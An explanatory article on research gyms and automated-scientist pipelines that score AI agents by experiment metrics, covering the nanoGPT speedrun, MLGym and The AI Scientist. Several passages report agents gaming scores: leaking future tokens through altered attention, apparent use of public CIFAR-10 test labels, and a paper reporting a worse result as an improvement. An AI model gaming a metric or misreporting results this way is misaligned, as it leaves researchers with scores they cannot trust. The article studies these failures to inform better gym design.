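# Research gyms that reward AI agents for improving an experiment's score

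## Machine-learning research as a reinforcement-learning environment

A research gym is a software environment in which an AI agent runs machine-learning experiments and receives a score for the result. The agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs commands and reads the output. It starts with a problem, a limit on computing time and a working solution called the baseline. The goal is to improve one number, the task metric, such as accuracy at labelling images or the minutes a training run takes. A program called the evaluator computes the metric from whatever the agent submits. The agent's gain is the difference between its score and the baseline's.

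Machine-learning research is easier to turn into a reinforcement-learning environment than research in most other sciences, because its experiments are programs. An agent can run one without a laboratory, often within minutes, and get a score. Researchers have used these scores to compare models, guide automated searches for better methods, and train models to do research. It is harder to tell whether a better score means better research, and that depends a good deal on how the experiments and their scores work.

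### Training runs, loss and seeds

A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training run feeds the network batches of examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. The optimizer is the rule that sets the size and direction of each shift. Hyperparameters are settings the researcher fixes beforehand, such as the batch size or the learning rate (how large the shifts are).

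The measure of wrongness is the loss. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-3.28}$, or about 3.8%, as if the model were guessing among 27 equally likely tokens.

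Researchers divide their data into three parts. The network learns its weights from the training set. The researcher compares versions of the method on the validation set, then measures the final choice once on the test set. This last step guards against unintentional cheating. If someone tries two hundred variants and keeps the one with the best validation score, it won partly because the method is good and partly because it happened to suit those examples. Luck plays a larger part as the number of variants grows, and an agent can try a great many.

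The score also depends partly on luck because of the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. The same code gives slightly different losses with different seeds, and this variation is called seed noise. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of nine agents ran 75 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, using bits per byte as the metric (a loss per byte of text instead of per token). The agents kept seven changes, and the score fell from 0.998 to 0.978, an average of about 0.003 per kept change. The seed noise was 0.001. On a single run, an improvement of only 0.001 would look the same as a lucky seed, so the agents confirmed each improvement on several seeds.

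### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, combines all of these parts in one small problem. Contestants compete to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The loss is measured on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) took the target from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy's code took 45 minutes, which was the baseline to beat.

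As of February 2025, the competition's rules barred contestants from altering the stream of training or validation tokens. The mean loss over repeated runs had to be at or below 3.28 at a significance level of $p<0.01$, meaning that a method whose true mean was above the target would produce logs that good less than one time in a hundred. Extra compiler settings were also banned, since they could save a few seconds of timed running but add half an hour of untimed preparation. Anything else was allowed. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* contains an older copy of the rules that also limited the model to 124 million active parameters per token, a limit absent from the 2025 rules.

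Rules like these determine what counts as progress. In January 2025 one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record, by using a better tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Jordan called the result very interesting but left it off the list because the tokens have to stay fixed. The speedrun also has no test set. Its score is the loss on the first 10,485,760 tokens of a public validation set, and contestants have chosen their methods by that score since 2024.

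The record fell quickly at first. A new optimizer, Muon, brought it down to 24.9 minutes by October 2024 and has since been used to train the large model Kimi K2. By January 2025 the record was about three minutes. It stayed near there until July, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts, and then fell again through dozens of small changes, most of which cut the time by less than 3%. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best human time at under 2.1 minutes in December 2025.

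That figure is now far out of date. In late October 2026, Brunborg (2026) reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* that a single change had cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. This was a reduction of 83.2%, compared with 81.4% for all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which earlier record-holders had left mostly idle, to build a lookup table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

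"Human record" has also become a loose term, because AI systems have contributed to the record. In February 2026 *Aster* (2026) described an AI system that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, mainly by refining kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU. Aster was the third AI system to contribute, after Hiverge and Locus, and each cut the time by less than 2%.

### Reinforcement learning and the Gym interface

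Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent takes an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation of the new situation and a reward, a number it tries to make large over time. The full situation is called the state, and the observation may show only part of it. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, and learning means improving the policy.

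In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) split the formal problem into an environment and a task. The environment is a triple $\langle S, A, P\rangle$: the possible states, the possible actions, and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The task adds $\langle R, \rho_0, \gamma, H\rangle$, where $R$ is the reward function, $\rho_0$ determines where an episode starts, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $H$ determines when the episode ends. For example, finding the exit and patrolling the corridors are two different tasks in the same maze environment.

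The speedrun fits this scheme fairly well. The state is everything on the machine, including the files and the half-trained weights. An action is an edit to the training script or a command that runs it, and the observation is the text that comes back, usually a log of losses and times. The transition from one state to the next is an actual training run, whose result varies with the random seed. The agent never observes its method's average loss over all seeds, which would be the most useful thing for it to know. Each run shows it the loss for one seed and takes minutes on eight GPUs.

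Different groups have built quite different tasks on the same ground:

- *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts training steps instead of seconds. The agent may edit one script, must leave the data, batch size and architecture alone, and has to reach 3.28 in fewer than the baseline's 3,325 steps. Faster kernels gain nothing here, so the task comes down to designing a better optimizer.
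- Si and colleagues fix the training time at 25 minutes and use $1/\text{loss}$ as the reward, so that no experiment runs much longer than another. They measure time to 3.28 only for the best solution.
- *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) runs the speedrun on eight older A100 GPUs, times the whole process from launch to exit, and kills it after 1,500 seconds.

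A score from one of these versions does not translate into a score on another, though all three go by the speedrun's name.

The word "gym" comes from OpenAI Gym, a software library released by Brockman and colleagues in 2016. Before it, researchers tended to write agent and environment together, so comparing two learning algorithms meant rewriting one of them. Gym separated the agent from the environment with a narrow interface. The agent calls `reset` to begin an episode and receives a first observation. It then calls `step` with an action and receives an observation, a reward and a flag indicating whether the episode is over. Any algorithm that can make those two calls can train on any environment that supports them, whether a video game or a multi-GPU machine.

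When the agent is a language model, improving the policy means changing the model's weights. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt the model samples a group of answers, and the evaluator gives each one a reward $r_i$. The method then computes how far each answer stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

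Training makes answers with positive $A_i$ more likely and those with negative $A_i$ less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the model. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Checking an answer in mathematics takes a fraction of a second, but in a research gym each answer is a proposed experiment that costs money to run.

### Three uses of a score

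People do three different things with an experiment's score, and much of the writing on automated research runs them together.

Benchmarks report the score as a measure of what an agent can do. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned successive speedrun records into 19 tasks. In each, the agent gets the previous record's script, sometimes with hints about the next improvement, and has to reproduce the speed-up. The models of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Prime Intellect's later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models over 153 autonomous runs on the version of the speedrun that counts steps. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and got down to 2,726 in a run of almost nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record. Neither comparison used the scores to train the models.

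A search procedure can also use the score to choose which attempts to build on. Si and colleagues had a model propose 80 changes to the speedrun script at a time, ran them all, and put the ones that beat the baseline into the prompt for the next round. Within ten rounds, the time to reach the target fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Their baseline was an early, slow version of the script, so the improved one was still about nine times slower than the best human solution at the time. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so what the search had found was stored only in the list of past attempts.

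The remaining use of the score is to update the model's weights. The same group used the same kind of score as the reward for training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better experiments. The trained model keeps what it learned after the search ends and could, in principle, apply it to other problems.

The distinction matters most when a score is wrong. For example, a bug might lower the loss by letting a training script read the tokens it should be predicting. In a benchmark, this spoils one entry in a table. A search will base its next round of attempts on the bug, and training will make the model more likely to write such bugs in future, perhaps on tasks where nobody is looking for them.

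Many environments called gyms have so far been used only to evaluate agents, not to train them. Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025) presented *MLGym* as the first Gym environment for AI research agents and designed it so that others could train agents in it, but the experiments they list among their contributions evaluate existing models.

### From a fixed menu to any line of code

Researchers were updating a model's weights based on the results of experiments before language-model agents existed. In 2017 Zoph and Le published a method called neural architecture search, in which a small network, the controller, designed an image-recognition network one choice at a time. For each layer it chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 or 7 and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. A program then built and trained the image-recognition network, and that network's accuracy on the validation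 set became the controller's reward. Over thousands of trials, the controller learned to produce better designs.

Zoph and Le's architecture search could only discover combinations of the options they had given it. It could not have proposed a new optimizer or detected that the data was in a bad order. A language-model agent starts from working code and may change any line of it. For Nathani and colleagues, the main difference from architecture search is that nobody has to list the possible methods in advance. An agent with a text editor could in principle have written the Muon optimizer in early 2024, when no one's list of options included it.

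The same freedom lets an agent change things that the task's author assumed would stay fixed. A system that could only choose filter sizes had no way to tamper with the validation set. In the speedrun environment of Si and colleagues, models several times altered the attention mechanism, the part of the network that draws on other tokens, in a way that leaked future tokens into the prediction. In response, the researchers froze the evaluation settings and made the final check predict one token at a time.

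Three similar kinds of task differ in what earns the score. Data-science competitions, such as those on Kaggle, also reward performance on a metric, but the task is to make good predictions on one dataset, usually for a problem that Nathani and colleagues consider already solved by existing methods. In replication tasks, the agent rebuilds the results of a published paper and a grader checks them against a rubric, so the right answer exists before the agent begins. In pipelines that write a whole paper, such as The AI Scientist (2024), a language model reviews the text and can grade it highly even when the experiment improved nothing.

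## How a research gym is built: MLGym

Researchers at Meta and four universities released MLGym in February 2025, along with MLGym-Bench, a set of 13 tasks. In each task, an agent starts from a working baseline and has 50 steps to improve it. The design is simple and well documented, so it is a good example of the decisions a builder has to make and how much they affect the scores.

### Agent, environment, dataset and task

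Nathani and colleagues split the software into four parts, so that a researcher can replace one without rewriting the others.

The agent is a wrapper around a language model. It takes in the earlier commands and their outputs and returns the next command. The default wrapper comes from SWE-agent, a 2024 system for fixing bugs in software projects, and it shows the model only its five most recent commands and their outputs. This keeps the prompt short, but by step 20 the agent can no longer see a result from step 10 unless it saved it in a file. MLGym also has a memory tool for storing results and a tool for searching research papers, but the agents in the published comparison used neither.

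The environment starts a Docker container, an isolated Linux system inside the host machine. It installs the packages a task needs, copies the code and data into a working directory, runs each command from the agent and returns the output. It follows the interface of *Gymnasium* (2024), the updated and maintained version of OpenAI Gym. The agent works in the container as a user without administrator rights, so the environment can control which files the agent can read or change. If the agent tries to edit a protected file, the editing tool returns a message explaining the refusal.

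A dataset is a short configuration file that points either to local files or to Hugging Face, a public repository of datasets and models. The environment copies local files into the container as read-only. For a Hugging Face dataset, the agent gets only the address and an instruction to use that dataset. The environment doesn't prevent the agent from using other data, but Nathani and colleagues expect that the evaluator would then fail or the score would be worse. Because datasets and tasks have separate files, several tasks can share a dataset, and a single task can use several datasets to test a method.

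The task ties everything together. Its configuration file names the datasets, the starting code, the time limit for training and the evaluator, which is a script the agent can read but cannot edit. Each task has its own evaluator because different problems call for different submissions. Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, list four types in the prompts they wrote for generating new MLGym tasks:

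- a table of predictions, which the evaluator compares with the right answers
- a trained model, with a configuration file for loading it
- a language model, which the evaluator runs on all the available GPUs
- a Python file, such as a game strategy, which the evaluator imports and runs

A table of predictions is not enough to score the reinforcement-learning tasks, so the agent submits several models trained from a fixed list of seeds. The evaluator runs the models in the task's environment and averages their rewards, which makes it harder to score well with one lucky training run.

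### One episode, from description to submission

In the CIFAR-10 task, for example, the agent has to sort small photographs into ten classes. The baseline gets 49.7% of the test images right.

The episode begins when the environment sets up the container and the model receives its instructions. The instructions describe the model as an autonomous machine-learning researcher, list the available commands and recommend reading the baseline script first. The goal is "to achieve the best possible score", and the predictions must go in a file called `submission.csv`. A counter shows that 50 steps remain.

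At each step the model writes a short discussion and exactly one command. Early commands mostly list files and open the baseline script. The agent then edits the code, perhaps replacing the network or changing the learning rate, and runs the training script. The editor rejects any change with a Python syntax error. The environment kills any Python command that takes longer than 30 minutes, or 40 for the captioning and language tasks, mainly so that agents cannot keep improving their scores by training bigger and bigger models. A half-hour training run uses one step, the same as opening a file.

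Once the script has written its predictions, the agent can call `validate`, which runs the evaluator on the current submission and returns the score on the test set. The agent can do this as often as it likes within its 50 steps and keep whichever changes raise the score. The test set can therefore be used as a validation set, which leaves no fresh data for checking the final submission. The instructions suggest that agents build their own validation sets, but the environment does not require it. Repeated testing can inflate a score somewhat, though not by enough to explain a rise from 50% to 90%.

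The episode ends when the agent calls `submit`, and the evaluator records the final score. If the agent runs out of steps first, the environment submits whatever is in the working directory. An average CIFAR-10 run took about four hours on one GPU.

Across all runs in the comparison, nearly half of the commands were edits. The agents called `validate` 1,066 times, or between four and five times per run, and searched files only 11 times. Some submitted as early as step five. When a run ended in an error, the error came from the evaluator three times out of four, usually because the submission was missing or in the wrong format.

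Nathani and colleagues ran each model four times on each task and report two scores. "Best submission" is the best final score from the four runs. "Best attempt" is the highest score that `validate` returned at any point, even if the agent later made its solution worse. The two can differ a lot, as on one of the game tasks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored 0.576 but its best submission scored 0.228.

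### The 13 tasks and the results of early 2025

The one data-science task is to predict house prices, starting from a simple linear model. In computer vision, the agent classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and writes captions for MS-COCO images. One of the two language tasks is to fine-tune BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge how two sentences relate (for instance, whether one follows from the other). The other is to train a small language model on FineWeb text, starting from an early version of the nanoGPT speedrun code.

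In the three reinforcement-learning tasks, the agent improves a program that trains a much smaller model to get through a maze, drive a car up a steep hill or play the arcade game Breakout. The 3-SAT task uses a classic logic puzzle in which a solver must find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. The agent writes the rule the solver uses to pick the next variable to try, and is scored on how long the solver takes on 100 puzzles.

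The last three tasks are repeated games, in which the agent writes a strategy to beat a fixed opponent whose code it can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. In Colonel Blotto, the players divide troops among battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

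The table gives the baseline and the best attempt by any of the five models that Nathani and colleagues compared.

| Task | Metric | Baseline | Best attempt | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | R² (higher is better) | 0.880 | 0.931 | o1-preview |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 0.497 | 0.895 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fashion-MNIST | accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| MS-COCO captions | BLEU (overlap with human captions) | 0.279 | 0.298 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
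| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Language modelling | loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 | o1-preview |
| Maze | average return | 15.7 | 48.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Mountain Car | average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 | o1-preview |
| Breakout | average score | 48.8 | 71.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 3-SAT | seconds (lower is better) | 16.2 | 13.7 | o1-preview |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | average reward | 2.372 | 2.632 | Llama 3.1 405B |
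| Battle of the Sexes | average reward | 1.023 | 1.444 | o1-preview |
| Colonel Blotto | average reward | −0.248 | 0.576 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Some of these gains are big. In language modelling, the loss fell from 4.673 to 3.966, which is like going from guessing among 107 equally likely tokens to guessing among 53. But Nathani and colleagues found that the models usually improved their scores by finding better hyperparameters. They saw no new algorithms or architectures, and did not consider the improvements substantial.

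The baselines left plenty of room for that kind of gain. A standard image network from 2015 gets more than 93% on CIFAR-10, so an agent that starts at 49.7% can improve a lot with textbook knowledge. Nathani and colleagues place their benchmark at "baseline improvement", the second-lowest of the six levels on their scale of research ability. The agents did much worse on captioning, where the baseline was harder to beat. Three of the five models never reached the baseline's score. Claude did not keep its winning attempt to the end of its run, and its best final submission scored 0.125, less than half the baseline.

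These results are for models from 2024, and current models are far stronger. The results still show what a gym of this design measures.

### Combining 13 metrics into one score

Accuracy, seconds and game points have no common unit, so averaging them would make little sense. Nathani and colleagues use performance profiles instead, a method that Dolan and Moré introduced in 2002 for comparing optimization software. It starts from the performance ratio, which measures how far a model fell behind the best model on one task. When higher scores are better, the ratio for model $m$ on task $t$ is

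$$r_{t,m} = \frac{\text{best score of any model on } t}{\text{score of } m \text{ on } t}$$

and when lower scores are better, the fraction is turned upside down. The best model gets exactly 1. On CIFAR-10 the best attempt was 0.895. o1-preview scored 0.857, so its ratio is 0.895/0.857 = 1.04. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.548, which gives 0.895/0.548 = 1.63.

The performance profile is the share of tasks on which a model stayed within a given distance $\tau$ of the best, with distance on a logarithmic scale:

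$$\rho_m(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } \log_{10} r_{t,m} \le \tau}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

For example, $\tau = 0.1$ means within a factor of about 1.26. o1-preview was that close to the best attempt on 11 of the 13 tasks, and Llama on 9. As $\tau$ grows, the curve rises towards 1, and it rises sooner for a better model. The final score is the area under this curve, called the AUP. For best attempts, the AUP was 1.150 for o1-preview, 1.142 for Claude, 1.140 for Gemini, 1.015 for Llama and 1.000 for GPT-4o.

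The ratio depends on whether the metric is written as accuracy or as error rate. o1-preview is only 4% behind Claude on accuracy, but it made 36% more mistakes (14.3% against 10.5%). More seriously, the ratio breaks down when scores can be negative. The Blotto baseline scored −0.248, which gives a ratio of 0.576/(−0.248) = −2.3. A negative number has no logarithm, and because −2.3 is less than 1, it would rank the baseline ahead of the best model. evaluma's *Performance Profiles*, the documentation for a package that computes these curves, describes the ratio as always at least 1, which is true only if all the scores are positive.

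All five models beat the Blotto baseline and scored above zero, so the comparison never required the logarithm of a negative number. But scores close to zero can also distort it. Llama's score of 0.043 gives a ratio of 13.4, by far the largest in the comparison, and this one game accounts for 47% of Llama's total distance from the best models. Adding 1 to every model's score would leave the ranking and the gaps between scores unchanged, but it would cut Llama's ratio to 1.5.

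Failures, however, are penalized lightly. A model that produces no valid solution, or does not beat the baseline, gets the baseline's own ratio plus 5%. Llama never produced a working language model, so its ratio for that task is 1.24. Its modest success on CIFAR-10, where it beat the baseline, was penalized more heavily, with a ratio of 1.63.

The published formula for the area also seems to contain a mistake. It is

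$$\text{AUP}_m = \int_1^{\tau_{\max}} \rho_m(\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the point at which every model's curve has reached 1. For best attempts that point is about 1.13, because of Llama's Blotto score. The curve is never higher than 1, so the area between 1 and 1.13 could not exceed 0.13, and yet the published values are all 1.0 or more. They do fit an integral from 0 to about 1.2. In that case the area has a simple form:

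$$\int_0^{1.2} \rho_m(\tau)\, d\tau = 1.2 - \text{mean of } \log_{10} r_{t,m} \text{ over the tasks}$$

The mean is 0.049 for o1-preview, which gives 1.151, and 0.184 for Llama, which gives 1.016. Both results match the published figures to within 0.001.

A model that was best at every task would score 1.2, and a score of zero would mean trailing the best by an average factor of about 16. On such a scale, percentages of an AUP are not very informative. Nathani and colleagues note that Gemini achieved 99% of o1-preview's AUP, but by the same measure GPT-4o achieved 87%, even though it failed to beat the baseline on four of the 13 tasks. The difference between two scores is more informative. The gap of 0.135 between o1-preview and Llama means that Llama's ratios were typically 1.36 times as large. Even these differences are valid only within one comparison, because adding a stronger model changes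 the best score on each task and therefore every model's ratios.

### Training on tasks in MLGym's format

Nathani and colleagues did not train an agent in MLGym. Cai and Behl later trained models on tasks in its format, though by imitation. To make the tasks, Cai and Behl had GPT-5 generate 1,000 machine-learning topics, find a public dataset for each, and write the configuration files, starting code and evaluator. A GPT-5 agent then tried each task. If the code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and could try to fix the code, up to a limit. This left 555 working tasks, with no human involvement. The procedure checks that a task runs and that an agent can get a score, but not that the score measures what the task description asks for.

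GPT-5 then attempted the tasks repeatedly, producing about 34,000 records of complete runs. Cai and Behl kept the 17,000 best and trained three small Qwen3 models to reproduce them step by step. On MLGym-Bench, the AUP rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Much of this improvement came from submitting valid results more often. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model produced no valid results in nine runs on the reinforcement-learning tasks, while the trained one succeeded in all nine. On the sentence-pair task, where the untrained model already produced valid results, training lowered accuracy from 83% to 54%. Cai and Behl acknowledge that practice with MLGym's format may explain part of the gains. But the trained models also did better on MLAgentBench, an older benchmark with different code and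 evaluators, where the 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.42.

The results are also noisy. In one variant, Cai and Behl took the example runs from the open model Qwen3-32B and measured an average gain of 3.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores clearly improved on one of the three evaluation seeds, declined on another and barely changed on the third.

The CIFAR-10 result looks wrong. The trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models each produced two valid runs out of three, and their average scores imply 100% accuracy in every valid run. A classifier built without using the test labels would be very unlikely to get every test image right. Those labels are public and come with the dataset, so the most likely explanation is that the agents found a way to use them.

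Cai and Behl call reinforcement learning "a natural next step" but point out two obstacles. Each attempt can include long training runs on GPUs, and different tasks have rewards on very different scales. GRPO would help with the scales because it scores each attempt relative to its group, but it wouldn't reduce the GPU time. At four hours each, eight attempts at CIFAR-10 would take 32 GPU-hours to produce one set of comparisons for updating the model.

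### Choices for anyone building a gym

If the starting code is a weak baseline, an agent has plenty of room to improve and can make gains well above the seed noise, but many of those gains will come from standard techniques. Gains over a strong baseline are more interesting but harder to tell from luck. Nathani and colleagues suggest making a task harder by removing the starting code or planting bugs in it. *ResearchGym* takes its strong baselines from published papers, keeping each paper's data, evaluator and comparison methods but withholding the method the paper proposed.

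MLGym stops the agent from editing the evaluator and local data but lets it change almost everything else. In the 3-SAT task, it also protects the solver, so the agent can change only the rule for choosing variables. A builder can be much stricter, as in the version of the speedrun that lets the agent change little besides the optimizer. Strict rules make it easier to say where a gain came from, but they also exclude any method that needs a change elsewhere. Letting the agent read the evaluator makes it less likely to submit a file in the wrong format, but also shows it exactly how to get a high score without solving the problem.

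MLGym measures an agent's budget in steps, so fixing a typo with one command uses as much of the budget as running a half-hour experiment. Its time limit applies to each command separately and does not cap total computing time. A script could save its half-trained weights and continue training in the next command, and 50 commands of 30 minutes add up to 25 hours.

The budget can even affect whether agents or humans score higher. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks in 2024. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, the humans were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a comparison at one budget can still be misleading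 about another.

*How often the agent sees its score.* Frequent feedback helps an agent improve, and in MLGym that feedback comes from the test set. Bespoke Labs' AutoResearch benchmark keeps feedback separate from the test set. An agent has 24 hours and can submit as often as it wants, and each submission returns a validation score and the time remaining. The agent never sees its score on the hidden test set, so it can't use that score to guide its work during a run. But if the hidden score were also the reward in reinforcement learning, each update would favour whatever had raised that score, and over many episodes the model would adapt to the test set.

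## Automated-scientist pipelines that search by experiment score

An MLGym agent has 50 steps, and the next attempt starts again from the baseline. A search program instead stores every attempt with its result, picks one to build on and asks the model for a further change. Several automated-research systems are versions of this loop:

```
attempts = [run(baseline)]
while budget remains:
    parent  = choose(attempts)         # what to build on
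    history = select(attempts)         # what the model gets to read
    code    = model(parent, history)   # a changed program
    result  = run(code)                # train and evaluate
    value   = judge(result)            # the metric, or a model's opinion
    attempts.add(code, result, value)
    discard(attempts)                  # give up on some branches
return best(attempts)
```

The model's weights stay fixed, but the function `judge` acts like the reward in reinforcement learning because it decides which attempts are kept. It can return the task metric, as in Si and colleagues' evolutionary search on the nanoGPT speedrun, or another model's assessment of the work. These two methods can favour quite different research.

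### The AI Scientist with templates

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described a pipeline that goes from an idea to a finished paper. It starts from a template, a small working experiment that a person has written, along with plotting code and a blank paper. There were three templates:

- **Diffusion.** A small network learns to generate two-dimensional shapes by removing noise step by step.
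- **Language modelling.** A small model learns to predict the next character of Shakespeare and two other texts.
- **Grokking.** A network learns modular arithmetic, and its validation accuracy jumps long after its training loss has levelled off. Nobody fully understands why.

For each template, a language model proposed about 50 ideas, with its earlier ideas in the prompt. It rated each one for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, then searched a database of papers and dropped ideas too close to existing work. The coding assistant Aider planned up to five experiments per idea and ran them in order, revising the plan after each result. If a run crashed or took too long, Aider received the error and could retry up to four times. The system then wrote the paper from its notes and plots, and a reviewer built on GPT-4o gave the paper an overall mark, following the guidelines of NeurIPS,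 a leading machine-learning conference.

This version did very little searching. Each experiment built on the one before. The score influenced Aider's next edit, but the pipeline didn't use it to select anything, and a bad score could not end an idea. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the diffusion template, 49 of 51 ideas passed the novelty check, 38 got through their experiments, and all 38 became papers.

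Lu and colleagues designed their system to add the reviewer's scores for finished papers to the archive that the model reads before proposing new ideas. In their experiments, they skipped this step so that they could generate all the ideas at once, and they saw no drop in the average score. The reviewer therefore only graded the finished papers. Claude's papers averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 on the three templates, while human reviewers give an accepted NeurIPS paper about 6. Each paper cost $10 to $15.

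One of the diffusion papers shows how a metric and a review can reflect different things. The system split the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail. On a dataset shaped like a dinosaur, this reduced the distance between generated and real data from 0.989 to 0.862. On another dataset the distance grew from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". A program comparing the numbers would have recorded one gain and one loss. The automated reviewer gave the paper a score of 5 and rejected it, citing the simple datasets and the extra computation. It came close to identifying the main technical fault but missed it. Lu and colleagues themselves found that the layer meant to enlarge the detail branch's input effectively left it the same size.

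The metric could also improve without a real advance. On the language-modelling template, a few ideas lowered the loss by leaking future tokens into the prediction. Another paper added "style" information to the model and got strong results, but the style labels appeared to be random. Lu and colleagues suspected that the model did better only because it had more parameters. The reviewer gave this paper a 5, the highest mark any paper received on that template.

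### Tree search without templates

In the next version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the model began with a short research proposal, chose public datasets and wrote the experiment's code from scratch. A person no longer had to write a template for every topic, but without the template's fixed baseline and metric, it was harder to tell which of two attempts was better.

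The search method came from AIDE, an earlier system for machine-learning engineering. AIDE gives each attempt a single score, such as validation accuracy, and uses the scores to decide which attempts to develop. Yamada and colleagues replaced that comparison with a language model that picks the most promising attempt based on the metrics, how training went and the quality of the plots.

The attempts form a tree, in which each node holds one experiment and its children are modified copies. To create a node, a language model writes a plan and code, and the program runs the code. If the code crashes, the program labels the node buggy. If it runs, a second script plots the results and a model that can read images checks the plots. If that model finds a missing legend or a misleading axis, the program also labels the node buggy. The program then picks several nodes to expand in parallel. With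 a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and has the language model repair it. Otherwise, it has the language model improve the best working node.

The search has four stages, each with its own tree:

1. Build a basic prototype. This ends when one runs.
2. Tune the hyperparameters. This ends when training curves settle and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the research plan until the computing budget runs out.
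4. Run ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see how much it matters, again until the budget runs out.

After each stage, a language model picks one node as the root of the next tree, and the search abandons the other branches. The system then repeats the chosen experiment with several random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. Because these repeats come after the choice, they show how much the chosen node's score varies but don't prevent a node from being chosen for a lucky score.

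*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and GPT-4o chose which working nodes to expand. Each node could run for up to an hour, and producing a whole paper took from several hours to more than 15.

### A reviewer's mark in place of the metric

The pipeline's best-known paper reports that a method the system proposed did not work. The method added a penalty to the loss to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. In tests on arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes made training worse. A research gym would have scored this method at zero or below, and a search by experiment score would have discarded it.

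The team submitted the paper to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6, for an average of 6.33. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Two other generated papers did not reach the acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so one success in three was below the workshop's usual rate.

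People also made some of the most important selections. The system produced about 40 ideas, and the team chose three. They ran the full pipeline several times on each idea with different seeds and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Nobody edited the code or the text. Yamada and colleagues compared their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could get one paper through review, and did not measure how often it would succeed.

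Reviewers who read only a paper cannot check its code. When the team inspected the code behind the successful submission, they found that about 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training examples. A gym with a fixed, separate test set would have prevented this particular error.

The 2026 system includes an automated reviewer that could replace the metric in a search. The model o4-mini writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's on papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepted and the share of rejected papers it rejected, was 66%. The figure was also 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two human committees judged the same papers.

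The similar totals hide opposite errors. The human committees turned down 52% of the papers that their counterparts had accepted, but let through only 17% of those their counterparts had rejected. The automated reviewer turned down 17% of the accepted papers and let through 52% of the rejected ones. How much an acceptance tells you depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{good paper})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad paper})}$$

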